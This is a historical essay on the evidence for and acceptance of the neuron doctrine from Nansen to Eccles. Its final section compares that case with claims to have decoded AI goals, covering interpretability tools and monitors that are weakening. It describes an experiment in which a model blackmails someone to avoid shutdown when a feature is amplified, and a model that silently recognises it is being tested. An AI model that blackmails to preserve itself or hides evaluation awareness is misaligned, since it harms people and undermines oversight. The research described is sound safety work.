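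Bock calls this the first explicit rebuttal of the reticular theory. It rebuts Gerlach's version well, in which the dendrites join, but Nansen left Golgi's version open. He thought that if nerve cells connect at all, they must do so through the branches of their axons, and he asked what was to prevent these branches from communicating. He had not seen them communicate, but he wrote that, given how intricate the structures were, "we need scarcely at present expect to do so".

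His own theory was close to Golgi's. He held that sensory nerve fibres arise where many slender fibrils join, and that dendrites only nourish the cell. He supposed that in a reflex the signal passes from the sensory fibre into the web of fibrils and out along a motor fibre, without going through any cell body. He also suggested that this web was the main seat of consciousness.

Historians who count Nansen among the founders of the neuron doctrine are therefore only partly right. He gave strong evidence against a network of dendrites, but he acknowledged that his methods could not be expected to show whether axon branches formed a network, which was the question that divided Golgi and Cajal.

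### The limit of a light microscope

Nansen's microscope was not to blame. He had the new apochromatic lenses from Zeiss, which removed most of the coloured fringes that had blurred earlier images at high magnification. But light waves spread out as they pass through any lens, however well made, and two points that lie too close together blur into one. Ernst Abbe, the physicist who designed Zeiss's lenses, had described this limit in 1873. The smallest distance at which an observer can distinguish two points depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects:

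smallest distance = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

For green light of 550 nanometres and an aperture of 1.4, about the highest an oil-immersion lens could reach, the resolution limit is 550 ÷ 2.8, or about 196 nanometres. The gap that Palay and Palade later photographed is about 20 nanometres wide, a tenth of that.

Many preparations made with the black reaction did not meet even this standard. Nansen advised against covering the slides with glass if they were to last, which made oil-immersion lenses hard to use. Golgi avoided this problem by mounting his sections on thin cover glasses and setting these into wooden slides with a square window. Without such a device, an observer needed a lens that worked in air. The numerical aperture of such a lens cannot exceed 1, so it could not resolve distances smaller than 275 nanometres.

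The limit is on how close two objects can be and still be told apart. A single black thread much thinner than 196 nanometres can still appear as a faint line, just as a distant star appears as a point of light. A microscopist might therefore have seen a fine bridge between two cells if it took the stain and nothing lay close to it. But he could not see whether the thread ran unbroken across the last few tens of nanometres.

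An observer using the black reaction could make opposite errors, mistaking two separate stained cells for a fused pair or mistaking the point where the silver stopped for the end of a branch.

### What a failure to find fusion is worth

A short calculation shows how much the evidential value of finding no fused junctions depends on the method's detection probability, the chance that it would show a fused junction as fused. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody at the time counted junctions in this way.

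Let *f* be the fraction of junctions that have fused, *s* the detection probability and *N* the number of junctions that an anatomist examines. At any one junction, the chance of seeing a fusion is *f* times *s*, so the chance of seeing none is 1 − *fs*. If the junctions are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no fusion in the whole sample is (1 − *fs*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For 300 junctions, this gives the following results:

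| Fraction fused (*f*) | Detection probability (*s*) | Chance of seeing no fusion in 300 junctions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.74 |

If one junction in twenty were fused, an anatomist who examined 300 junctions with a method that never missed a fusion would almost certainly find at least one. Finding none would therefore be excellent evidence that fusion is rarer than that, favouring complete separation over 5 per cent fusion by nearly five million to one. If his method caught only one fusion in a hundred, he would probably find none whether 5 per cent of junctions were fused or all were separate, and the same result would favour separation by less than 1.2 to one.

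The third row is more favorable to the neuron doctrine. If every junction were fused, even a method that detected one fusion in a hundred would miss all of them only about one time in twenty. An unsuccessful search is therefore better evidence against a general network than against occasional fusion, so Nansen was wise to add "as a rule". But in the last row, a still weaker method would usually miss even a universal network.

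More searching helps up to a point. Kölliker, Retzius and others must have looked at far more than 300 endings between them. If one junction in twenty were fused and each fusion had a 0.01 probability of being detected, the chance of seeing none in about 6,000 junctions would be 0.05. This assumes that every fused junction had the same small chance of being visible. If some were too fine for any light microscope, observers would have missed them no matter how many slides they examined.

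Nobody could measure *s*. Anatomists would have had to stain junctions they already knew to be fused and count how many looked fused, but they knew of none in the vertebrate nervous system. Nansen's remnants of cell division come closest, since they show that he could recognise a fairly broad bridge between two cell bodies. But he did not expect to see a connection between the finest axon branches even if one existed. So the detection probability was probably fairly high for coarse unions and very low for the fine ones that Golgi's theory required.

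### Two stains, one microscope

Cajal's main reply to doubts about the black reaction was that Ehrlich's methylene blue gave the same picture. If, for illustration, each stain independently stopped short in one axon in ten, both would stop short in the same axon only one time in a hundred. The agreement was therefore good evidence for what both stains could show, such as the route an axon takes and the cells around which it branches.

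It could not do the same for the junction itself, because anatomists viewed both the dye and the silver stain through light microscopes, and neither stain could improve on the microscope's resolution limit of 196 nanometres.

The agreement also came late. Ehrlich introduced his method in 1886, but Dogiel and Cajal did not publish their studies of the cerebellum using it until the mid-1890s. Waldeyer therefore could not have relied on the agreement in 1891, though it could strengthen the case for the baskets in 1906.

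Other stains produced conflicting pictures of nervous tissue. In 1996 the historian of biology Olaf Breidbach repeated the techniques of the period to see how they had affected the dispute. He traced the rival theories to differences in procedure and concluded that anatomists could not resolve the matter on their own until they had the electron microscope. These differences explain much of the dispute over neurofibrils, in which each side had its favourite stain, but less of the one between Golgi and Cajal, who used the same stain and still disagreed about the ends of axons. Nor does a conflict between stains by itself discredit evidence that did not depend on seeing the last gap between two cells.

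### Cells that start out separate

Wilhelm His had evidence of this kind from human embryos stained with haematoxylin. He found that at an early stage the future nervous system is a mass of independent cells. He then saw that the growing axons were continuous with nerve cells that had finished dividing (Tamariz and Varela-Echavarría, 2015, *The discovery of the growth cone and its influence on the study of axon guidance*).

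In the embryo, an observer does not have to resolve a junction between nerve cells, because none has formed yet. A growing axon may be many thousandths of a millimetre from the cell it will eventually meet, a gap that an ordinary microscope can easily show. If nerve cells had begun as one continuous mass, His would have had a good chance of noticing.

He went further when he wrote that anatomists could form a simpler idea of the nervous system if they stopped assuming that a fibre must be continuous with a part to affect it. This was sensible advice, but it was not based on anything he had seen in an embryo. His work supported the claim that each neuron grows from a single cell, but because separate cells can fuse later, as muscle cells do, it left open whether neurons in an adult touch or fuse.

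Haematoxylin also made long fibres hard to follow because it colours so many cells at once. Victor Hensen had proposed that nerve fibres arise from cells that fuse with one another, and ruling this out required finding the growing end of a single axon.

In 1890 Cajal used the black reaction to follow axons that cross from one side of the spinal cord to the other in chick embryos on the third and fourth days of incubation. Each axon ended in a cone-shaped lump with small thorns, which he called the growth cone. The same year, Michael von Lenhossék also described axons that push forward with a free end, though he did not mention a special structure at the tip.

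The growth cone is better evidence of a free end than an axon that simply stops. If silver had failed to fill the last part of a fibre, the black line would probably break off or fade at an arbitrary place, rather than end in a thorny swelling in axon after axon. Cajal had therefore found positive evidence that axons ended freely, at least while they were growing.

He still had to reconstruct the movement from dead embryos of different ages. Nobody had yet watched an axon grow, so a determined opponent could dispute how the stages fitted together. Soon after the Nobel lectures, Ross Harrison kept pieces of embryonic nervous tissue alive outside the body and saw fibres extend from single cells. This observation confirmed what the anatomists of 1891 and 1906 had inferred without it.

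### Cells that waste away alone

Forel studied how nerve cells waste away. In Munich in the 1870s he had been an assistant to Bernhard von Gudden, who operated on newborn animals, usually within the first few days of life. Gudden damaged a nerve or a part of the brain, let the animal grow, and then looked for the parts that had wasted away. In an older animal, cutting a fibre mainly destroys the part separated from the cell body, but in a newborn the cell body may waste away as well.

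When Forel cut the roots of nerves that leave the brain, the motor cells from which they came atrophied. The damage was sharply confined to the cells whose fibres he had cut. In January 1887 he set out his conclusion that each cell is in contact with the next but not continuous with it. Garrison and colleagues credit him with formulating the neuron theory independently of His.

This method also avoids the limit of the microscope. The injury marks the whole cell, so the anatomist doesn't need to see where one cell ends and another begins. He only has to tell shrunken cells from healthy ones, and both are many times larger than 196 nanometres. If the cell body and the axon belonged to different units, the doctrine would be false, and cutting the axon should have left the distant cell body unharmed.

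In *The Relationship of Nerve Activity to Nerve Substance*, a chapter of his book on hypnotism, Forel wrote that histological appearances are often very difficult to make out. He thought the most important proof came from embryology and from degeneration, which stays within one neuron whether the injury is to the cell or to its fibre. His judgement about the weakness of the pictures was sound, and he had no stake in the success of Cajal's slides.

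But the evidence established less about fusion than Forel thought. Damage should stop at a cell's border if the cells only touch, but it might also stop there if they were joined by a very narrow bridge, wide enough to carry a signal but too narrow to carry the materials that keep a cell alive. To that extent, Golgi was right that degeneration did not exclude close connections. To rule out such bridges, Forel would have had to know how much nourishment they could carry, and this was impossible to measure, as was the detection probability of a stain.

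Evidence from degeneration therefore strongly supported the doctrine's claims that the cell body and its fibre form one unit in the adult and that the fibre depends on the cell body to survive. It gave weaker support to the claim that neurons touch without fusing, and none to the claim that single neurons are the units of function.

### What the next fifteen years added

Evidence about the origin and nutrition of nerve fibres improved greatly between 1891 and 1906, mostly through the experiments on cut nerves that Ramón y Cajal described in his Nobel lecture. Once the new fibres had entered the far part of the nerve, they branched again, and the swellings at their tips always pointed away from the spinal cord. This is what one would expect if the fibres grow outward, and it is hard to explain if they form on the spot from a chain of cells. Cajal pointed out that the results did not depend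 on his own stain. Purpura, a pupil of Golgi, had reached the same conclusion with silver chromate, and Krassin, in St Petersburg, had reached it with methylene blue. As with the growth cone, the investigators were reporting something they saw, not the absence of something they might have missed.

The new stains for neurofibrils reopened the question of fusion in a different form. Apáthy and Bethe held that these threads are the true conductors and pass from one cell into the next. Cajal replied that the threads form small meshes and loops in the finest nerve endings on an adult rabbit's muscles. He argued that they could not be the only conductors if they did not reach the free ends of the branches. He also found that the threads change with an animal's condition. They had gathered into thick cords in the large motor cells of hibernating lizards, and cooling a young rabbit to 10 degrees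 for six hours altered them too.

The loops were a fair reply to the claim that the threads must continue into the next cell, at least at the endings where Cajal could see them. But reduced silver missed many endings, so he could not safely generalise from the ones it showed. The changes in cold animals were even weaker evidence, because threads could thicken or form bundles and still run from cell to cell.

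The case for separate cells had become less secure in one respect. French notes that when Sherrington wrote *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* in 1904, he believed that Apáthy and Bethe had superseded Schäfer and that jellyfish nerves were continuous after all. Waves of contraction can travel in either direction along a strip of jellyfish, while Cajal's rule of dynamic polarization required one-way traffic in higher animals. Because he thought jellyfish nerves were continuous, Sherrington took this contrast as support for the idea that the junctions between vertebrate nerve cells act as valves.

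In 1935 he fully acknowledged that Schäfer had been right. Signals can therefore travel both ways between fibres that do not fuse, so the contrast with the jellyfish could not show that the cells of higher animals are separate. The delay in reflexes that Sherrington attributed to the junctions was better evidence, because it concerned the vertebrate spinal cord and did not depend on what anyone could see there. But neither a delay nor a valve shows what structure produces it, so a physiologist could accept both and leave the question of fusion open.

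### Support for each claim

By 1891, some parts of the doctrine had much better support than others, and over the next fifteen years the weaker parts caught up unevenly. In the table below, support is strong if the evidence would very probably have looked different had the claim been false, moderate if the evidence excluded some serious alternatives but not others, and weak if the evidence could easily have looked the same either way.

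| Claim | Support in 1891 | Support in 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| **One cell in origin** | Moderate to strong. His had seen separate cells in embryos and Cajal had found growth cones, but nobody had watched an axon grow. | Strong. Experiments on cut nerves answered the revived theory that fibres form from chains of cells. |
| **One cell in the adult** | Strong. Deiters had teased out whole cells, the black reaction showed body and branches together, and Forel found that cell bodies atrophied when he cut their fibres. | Strong. Methylene blue and the neurofibril stains gave the same result. |
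| **Contact without fusion** | Moderate against a general network of dendrites. Weak against fine or occasional fusions between axon branches and other cells. | Somewhat better, with more regions, animals and stains. The limit of the microscope remained, and Apáthy, Bethe and Held reported continuity. |
| **Functional unit** | Weak. Anatomists inferred function from shape, and no one could record from a single nerve cell. | Weak to moderate. Work on reflexes favoured definite pathways, but not the single neuron as the unit. |
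| **Nutritive unit** | Strong. Waller and Forel had shown that damage usually stays within the injured cell. | Strong. New fibres grew from the stump still connected to its cells. |
| **Dynamic polarization** | Weak to moderate. Cajal and van Gehuchten generalised from sense organs, where the direction of the signal was clear. | Moderate for the direction of traffic through whole circuits. Weak as a rule about every neuron. |

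## When the doctrine was accepted, by whom and in what sense

The evidence for the doctrine's claims was uneven in 1891 and still was in 1906. Anyone who says that scientists accepted the doctrine too early therefore has to say when they accepted it, which claims they accepted, and whether they believed those claims or only used them as working hypotheses.

### Conflicting dates

Modern accounts disagree about when the neuron doctrine was accepted. *The dendritic spine story* says that by the end of the nineteenth century it was the most accepted theory of how the nervous system is organised. Giné, Martínez and colleagues (2019), in *The Women Neuroscientists in the Cajal School*, write that at the start of the twentieth century most researchers in the field were still "open or cryptic" reticularists. *Domingo Sánchez y Sánchez (1860–1947)*, an article on one of Cajal's collaborators, likewise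 says that the network theory was the current one at the end of the nineteenth century and that most authors supported it.

The first two papers both have an author at the Instituto Cajal in Madrid, so national loyalty does not explain the difference. Each account makes its claim in a sentence or two of background, without counting scientists. Hidden reticularists would be hard to count anyway, because scientists who kept their belief in the network to themselves left historians little evidence.

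People at the time also disagreed about the doctrine's standing. In December 1906 Golgi said that it was losing favour, but that most specialists still held it. According to Bock, the network theory, not the neuron doctrine, was losing favour by then.

Seven months later, in July 1907, Cajal answered another report that the doctrine was in decline. His friend Eduardo García Solá, a pathologist and rector of the University of Granada, had written of the "decadence of the neuron". Cajal replied that García Solá's alarm was excessive and came "a little too late". *The Renaissance of the Neuron Doctrine* (Partsalis, Blazquez and Triarhou, 2013) gives the reply in English.

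The second half of that remark is a concession. Cajal admitted that until 1903 most published work on how nerve fibres grow and regenerate had followed the theory that they form from chains of cells, and that panic had spread among the doctrine's defenders. Even van Gehuchten gave up part of his position. He still thought the adult nerve cell was a unit but allowed that many embryonic cells might together form one axon. Cajal dated the doctrine's recovery to the three years before he wrote. If Cajal was right, Golgi's remark about decline had some basis in 1903 but was out of date when Golgi made it.

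Cajal was a party to the dispute and enjoyed telling a story of rescue, so he may have exaggerated the danger to the doctrine. But he named the people who had switched to the chain theory, and several were prominent. His account also shows that the doctrine's popularity did not closely follow the evidence. The claim that each neuron grows from a single cell was one of the better supported claims in 1891, yet it lost many supporters around 1903.

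### Waldeyer's articles and the spread of a word

Many of the first people to accept the doctrine had examined nervous tissue themselves. In his Nobel lecture, Cajal credited the doctrine partly to the observations of Kölliker, Lenhossék, van Gehuchten, Edinger, Lugaro and his own brother Pedro on vertebrates, and to those of Retzius on invertebrates. Kölliker had repeated Cajal's work using Cajal's technique. Waldeyer's 1891 articles reached a wider audience through a medical weekly, few of whose readers are likely to have prepared silver-stained slides of the cerebellum.

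García Solá thought that Waldeyer had done his own research on the question, which Cajal called a very common error in Spain. According to Cajal, Waldeyer had summarised the work of Cajal, His, Kölliker, Lenhossék and Retzius, reproduced the most compelling figures and supplied a name. But Cajal was more generous here than in his autobiography, and granted that Waldeyer had synthesised the findings brilliantly and backed them with his great authority.

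Scientists routinely accept theories on the strength of a good review, which is reasonable if the reviewer reports the work accurately and the people who did it were competent. But those who accepted the neuron doctrine because of Waldeyer's review added no evidence for it, so the number of believers in the 1890s is a poor guide to how many people had checked the observations.

The spread of Waldeyer's word "neuron" also makes the doctrine's acceptance hard to date. *Wilhelm Waldeyer*, an article on his life and writings, says that his part in the theory's acceptance "was not straightforward", because a number of authors preferred other terms. Golgi complained that by 1906 many authors were writing "neuron" where they meant only "nerve cell", and that common usage had made this legitimate. An author could therefore use the word without holding any view about whether the cells fuse, so a historian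 who dates the doctrine's acceptance by its vocabulary will probably date it too early.

### Britain and France

The doctrine reached Britain mainly in print. Barbara (2006) reports in *The physiological construction of the neurone concept (1891–1952)* that the *Journal of Anatomy and Physiology* carried translated studies by Cajal, van Gehuchten, Kölliker and Luigi Sala in 1891 and 1892. Schäfer reviewed the doctrine in an 1893 article in *Brain*, "The nerve cell considered as the basis of neurology". Few British histologists worked extensively with the new stains before 1900, so most British readers must have relied on observations that no one around them had repeated.

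Mathias Duval, professor of histology at the Paris medical faculty, wrote the preface to a French edition of Cajal's work. He attributed Cajal's success, and Golgi's smaller impact, to the role physiologists already gave nerve cells in spinal reflexes. If Duval was right, some readers accepted the doctrine because it fit what they already believed about reflexes. That was reasonable to the extent that those beliefs had their own evidence, but it was not evidence about how axons end.

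Duval then built on the doctrine, proposing in 1895 that people fall asleep when the branches of their neurons draw apart, which reduces the number of contacts, and wake when the branches move back. Micheline Stefanowska looked for related changes in the spines on dendrites after giving animals morphine, chloral hydrate or chloroform. Physiologists attacked Duval's theory as pure speculation, and Cajal came to share their view. René Legendre, a French histologist, wrote in his 1909 thesis that theories of this kind exaggerated the neuron theory.

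Barbara finds that French physiologists accepted the nerve cell as an anatomical unit without reservation but saw no use for it as a unit of function. Albert Dastre, professor of physiology at the Sorbonne, thought that the neuron concept contributed nothing to understanding the general properties of the nervous system. He and his colleagues wanted to explain the impulse by physics and chemistry, and they held that the cell body only nourished its fibres. Dastre's student Louis Lapicque later argued that an impulse passes between two nervous elements when they respond to a current at similar speeds.

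Much of Lapicque's system did not last, but the French physiologists' division of the doctrine matched the evidence available in 1900 fairly well. The unity of the adult cell had strong support, while the claim about function had very little. Their motives were partly institutional, because they were trying to free their field from anatomy. Even so, their position shows that a scientist in 1900 could accept the neuron without accepting everything the textbooks said about it.

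### The neurofibril opposition

From the late 1890s the most serious dissent came from Apáthy and Bethe. In Cajal's summary of their theory, neurofibrils are separate threads that run side by side through the dendrites, the cell body and the axon without branching or joining. They alone carry the impulse, and the substance around them only feeds the cell. The cell body is only a place where independent conductors cross, and the true unit of the nervous system is the neurofibril. This challenged the doctrine more deeply than Golgi's network did, because a neuron would not be a unit of function even if it had grown from a single cell. Golgi quoted Bethe's remark that treating cells as the centre of nervous activity was "only a morphological speculation".

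Bethe also needed a route by which neurofibrils could pass from one cell to the next. He thought it was the Golgi net, his name for the net that covers the surface of many nerve cells. He thought that fibres from other cells joined this net from outside, and that bridges connected it to the neurofibrils inside.

Bethe let Cajal study his original slides. Cajal reported that Bethe's stain had not coloured the axon endings and that Bethe had mistaken the surface net for them. Under better lenses, the net and the neurofibrils lay one above the other and did not join. Cajal added that his own reduced silver stain, which coloured neurofibrils and nerve endings, never showed the net, so the net could not be nervous tissue. His conclusion was right, but this last argument was weaker, since reduced silver also missed many real endings.

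Cajal attributed the opposition partly to young investigators' eagerness to make a reputation, which did not address what they had seen. His stronger argument was that his opponents contradicted one another. Golgi's network consisted of axon branches and Bethe's of neurofibrils. Franz Nissl rejected Golgi's network and believed in a "central grey", but Golgi complained that Nissl could define it only as whatever lay between the cells and the ends of the myelinated fibres. Cajal counted six or eight incompatible hypotheses. So even if most researchers around 1900 did favour some kind of continuity, as Giné and colleagues believe, there was no single alternative to the neuron doctrine that most of them accepted.

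The chain theory of nerve fibres, which Bethe also championed, lost its leading supporters one after another. Marinesco, Levi and Medea changed sides after seeing the results of Perroncito and Cajal. Anton Dohrn, whom Cajal called almost the founder of the theory, studied stingray embryos and gave up the view he had defended for ten years. Bethe himself conceded that the new fibres in a scar, and perhaps those beyond it, might grow from the stump still connected to the spinal cord. Partsalis and colleagues cite Frixione's 2009 paper on Cajal's "second great battle" for the doctrine, and credit Cajal's long 1908 reply to Apáthy with ending the campaign.

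By then acceptance was better supported than in 1891, because capable opponents had tried for a decade to show that nerve fibres do not grow out of single cells, and new observations had led several of them to change their minds publicly. This is good evidence that each fibre grows out of a single cell, but much weaker evidence about the junctions between cells.

### Held's fused terminals and the defence of 1933

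Hans Held was harder to answer than Bethe. He did not rely on the surface net, which he attributed to the glia. He had also used Cajal's stain on salamander and bird embryos, and Cajal counted the results in the doctrine's favour. But Held looked for fusion in the terminal boutons. He argued, partly from evidence obtained with the same stain, that the neurofibrils inside a bouton continue into the mesh of neurofibrils inside the next cell.

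Cajal dismissed Held's hypothesis as another conjecture drawn from misread slides, but he could not refute it as he had refuted Bethe. The surface net was coarse enough for a good lens to show whether it touched the threads beneath. The dispute with Held concerned a distance too small for any light microscope to resolve. In 1907 Cajal predicted that Held's hypothesis would replace that of Bethe and Apáthy and that the controversy would "only change its theater".

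He was still answering it a quarter of a century later, in *¿Neuronismo o reticularismo?* (1933), which again set out his evidence for the neuron doctrine. A German version with 92 figures appeared in a handbook of neurology in 1935. Its inclusion in a handbook suggests that the doctrine was by then standard teaching, although Cajal, its chief advocate, still thought it needed defending. In November 1934, a month after Cajal's death, the neuroanatomist Christofredo Jakob told a meeting in Buenos Aires that the free endings of axons had once been the revelation of a new world but now seemed trivial.

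Jakob and Cajal could both be right. In 1934, hardly anyone disputed that axons run to particular cells and branch around them, but no one had yet seen what lay between a bouton and the cell it touched. Partsalis and colleagues credit the definitive proof to electron microscope work in Montevideo, which Clemente Estable, a former pupil of Cajal, published with Reissig and Eduardo De Robertis in 1954.

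### Sherrington's synapse

Charles Sherrington is often credited with deciding the matter much earlier. Burke (2007) writes in *Sir Charles Sherrington's the integrative action of the nervous system* that Sherrington's 1906 book settled the debate for mammals in favour of the neuron doctrine. Sherrington opens the book by placing cell theory "in the very framework of the argument" about nervous reactions (quoted in the University of Oxford's account of the book).

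Sherrington's own statement about the junction, which *The dendritic spine story* reprints at length, is more guarded. He left it to histologists to find out whether a surface separates one neuron from the next. In some invertebrates, he wrote, the observations of Apáthy, Bethe and others indicated that many nerve cells are continuous, and in several of these animals no one could demonstrate the one-way conduction found in spinal reflexes. In vertebrates the histological evidence "on the whole" favoured a surface of separation, and he therefore thought it "likely" that the junctions in a spinal reflex involve one. Since a membrane across the path of the impulse would probably matter a great deal to physiologists, he found it convenient to have a term, "synapse", for this kind of junction.

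So the book left the anatomical question open, and Sherrington did not say that it was settled. But the book showed how much a physiologist could explain by assuming separate neurons. As examples, *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* lists reflex delay, inhibition, and summation, in which stimuli too weak to act alone produce a reflex when they arrive together or in quick succession. All three are hard to explain if impulses run through a continuous network.

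Sherrington's later experiments relied on the same assumption. In work he published with two colleagues in 1926, he stimulated several sensory nerves one at a time, measured the reflex contraction each produced in a muscle, and added the contractions together. According to Barbara, the total was greater than the strongest contraction the muscle could produce when stimulated directly. Suppose 100 motor neurons control a muscle and each of two sensory nerves can excite 70 of them. The two reflexes add up to 140 motor neurons, but the muscle has only 100, so at least 40 must respond to both nerves. Sherrington concluded that paths from different nerves converge on the same motor neurons.

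He also found that a stimulus through one path, though too weak to move the muscle, could strengthen a contraction produced through another. He inferred that a motor neuron can be partly excited without firing, and called this its "central excitatory state".

These arguments require motor neurons that receive signals from some paths and not from others. But like the delay in reflexes, they do not require a gap, since the sums would have been the same if thin one-way bridges had joined the cells. Sherrington could therefore base his work on the neuron for decades while any account of the junction's structure was still only probable.

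### A neuron of the physiologists' own

Barbara argues that physiologists built their own concept of the neuron rather than simply taking over the anatomists', and that it was complete only in 1952. Sherrington had only inferred his motor neurons from the pull of muscles. In the late 1920s Edgar Adrian, at Cambridge, recorded impulses from single nerve fibres. He found that light could excite a single retinal ganglion cell from an area wider than the spread of its dendrites. Signals from many light-sensitive cells therefore had to converge on it through the cells in between, which was direct evidence of the arrangement Sherrington had inferred.

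The next dispute was about whether the cell body does anything besides nourish its fibres. In the 1930s John Eccles recorded slow voltage changes from ganglia, which are clusters of nerve cells outside the brain and spinal cord. The changes were larger closer to the cell bodies, so he concluded that they arose there. American physiologists who studied isolated nerve fibres thought this speculative. One of his critics, Rafael Lorente de Nó, who had trained with Cajal, described the neuron in 1935 as "a nerve fibre provided with a trophic centre and two specialized endings". He attributed the effects that Eccles placed inside the cell to circuits of other neurons. More than forty years after Waldeyer's articles, neither man doubted that neurons are separate cells, but they still disagreed about whether the cell as a whole does anything that a fibre cannot.

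Eccles settled much of this by recording from inside the motor neurons of cats. His 1952 account gave the cell's resting voltage and the size of its impulse, and described the smaller voltages that arise at synapses. Barbara therefore dates the acceptance of the neuron as a functional unit, on evidence from single cells, to about sixty years after its acceptance as an anatomical one. Seven years after Eccles's account, Theodore Bullock was already raising his doubts about the neuron as the functional unit.

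### Believing the doctrine and working with it

Sherrington could use the neuron without being certain about the junction because there is more than one way to accept a theory. Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists can reasonably pursue a theory that has recently been solving problems faster than its rivals, even if they do not yet have enough evidence to accept it. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), distinguished belief, a disposition to feel that something is true, from acceptance, a policy of using it as a premise. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that accepting a theory means believing only what it says about observable things and committing oneself to work within it. His version fits this case badly because he counts as observable only what people can perceive without instruments, which excludes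 nearly everything in the dispute, including the nerve cells.

The early adopters met Laudan's standard. Between 1888 and 1891 Cajal and those who followed him found where axons end in the cerebellum, the retina and the spinal cord, and supporters of the network theory had no comparable findings. But the standard is lenient. It would also have allowed a young anatomist in 1900 to work on neurofibrils, since research on them was rapidly producing new stains and observations. The standard justifies choosing the neuron as a subject for research, but not, by itself, teaching the doctrine to medical students as settled.

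Cohen's distinction is more useful here, provided it is not just an after-the-fact excuse. One way to check is to ask which premises a scientist's work required. An anatomist who traced a pathway by following degenerating fibres needed each fibre to depend on its own cell body, which was well supported in 1891, but could leave open what happened at the junction. Guillery had this use in mind when he called the doctrine a tool. Sherrington needed definite routes and some kind of barrier, and he said the barrier was only likely. Duval's theory of sleep required branches that could separate and meet again. It was false if the cells were fused, and the evidence that they touched without fusing was weak.

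Cajal is the hardest case because he sometimes presented the neuron doctrine as plain observation and sometimes went beyond what he could observe. In 1888 he said that each nerve cell could be called "an absolutely autonomous physiological canton", a claim about function that anatomical slides could not establish. In 1907 he insisted that the neuron concept of His and Forel was not a theory but a simple expression of observed facts. Later in the same article, he said that His and Forel had proposed it without proof, as one conjecture among many. His own research, he said, had given it a foundation, and it had then become "scientific dogma".

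Yet Cajal also denied that his work depended on the doctrine. He wrote that if someone discovered the joining threads he had imagined in his Nobel lecture, he would have to erase no more than a couple of paragraphs from his books and 180 monographs. The courses of the pathways, the collaterals and the cell types would remain. He promised to join the reticularists if anyone showed him one clear and constant fact in their favour, however small. He ended by calling the neuron the truth, "or so it seems".

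In these passages, Cajal seems to use the doctrine as a framework and keep his observations separate from it, but the separation was incomplete. He listed the "determination of contacts" among the results that would survive the discovery of threads joining the cells. Such threads would have cast doubt on whether the cells merely touch, so he had come to treat an interpretation of his slides as an observation.

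We can therefore use this distinction to defend Sherrington, the researchers who traced pathways, and Cajal in his more careful moments, but not Gowers's 1897 statement that the branches of nerve cells are discontinuous. Gowers presented this to a hospital audience as fact rather than as a working premise, nearly sixty years before anyone saw the gap.

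## What the case implies for claims to have decoded an AI system's goals

Gowers stated as fact what the evidence had only made likely. AI researchers risk the same error when they announce that they have discovered a system's goals. This comparison is the report's own, so its value depends on how closely the evidence in the two fields matches.

The systems in question are large language models, which are networks of simple arithmetic units with billions of adjustable numbers. Companies train them first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. Training changes the numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, without engineers writing goals into it, and different internal arrangements might produce the same score. A goal here is whatever inside the model steers its actions towards some outcome across many situations. If that is not the outcome the developers intended, they need to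 know before they trust the model with important work.

### What such claims rest on

Researchers look for a model's goals by putting it in constructed situations and recording what it does. They also read its chain of thought, which is the reasoning many models write out before they answer or act, and examine its activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text.

People need a tool to interpret activations. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each activation, which is a list of numbers, from a few active units out of many thousands. Researchers call these units features and hope that each one corresponds to a concept. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of the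 model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, turned away from its long-term aim of explaining their mechanisms in full. Full explanations had proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this method, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

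Lindsey also expects written reasoning to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A day earlier, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given a similar assessment of the whole field, writing in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

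### Dividing the claim

The neuron doctrine was easier to assess once its claims stood apart. "We have decoded this model's goal" also contains several claims:

1. The model behaves in a certain way in the situations that researchers tested.
2. Some pattern of internal activity accompanies the behaviour.
3. That pattern helps to cause the behaviour.
4. The pattern works as a goal, so that it steers the model towards the same outcome in new situations.
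5. The model has no other important goal that the researchers missed.

The second claim does not establish the third, as an experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that were both active on the word "green". The features responded to similar passages and promoted similar words, so anyone labelling them would have given both the same label. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect on it. That other feature seemed to concern green as a numerical colour code, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the code.

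They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates, and was scored on a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only examples of the text that activated each feature, which are the usual basis for a label. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw which words each feature promoted and which later features each one fed into. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Still, labels that identify the cause only slightly better than chance are weak evidence for a claim about goals.

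The same researchers looked at several features related to desperation. In their test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that it could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the set-up as a test and refuses. Amplifying one of the features made it blackmail the person, while amplifying the others did not. This is good evidence for the third claim in that scenario. It is not yet evidence that Haiku has a goal of preserving itself, because a feature that can cause blackmail when amplified may have little effect otherwise.

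### What the tool would show if the rival account were true

Cajal looked for fusions between nerve cells without knowing how likely his stain was to reveal one if it existed. Users of sparse autoencoders had a similar gap in their knowledge. They judged the tool partly by how readable its features were, but readable features are good evidence of what a network has learned only if an untrained network would yield fewer of them.

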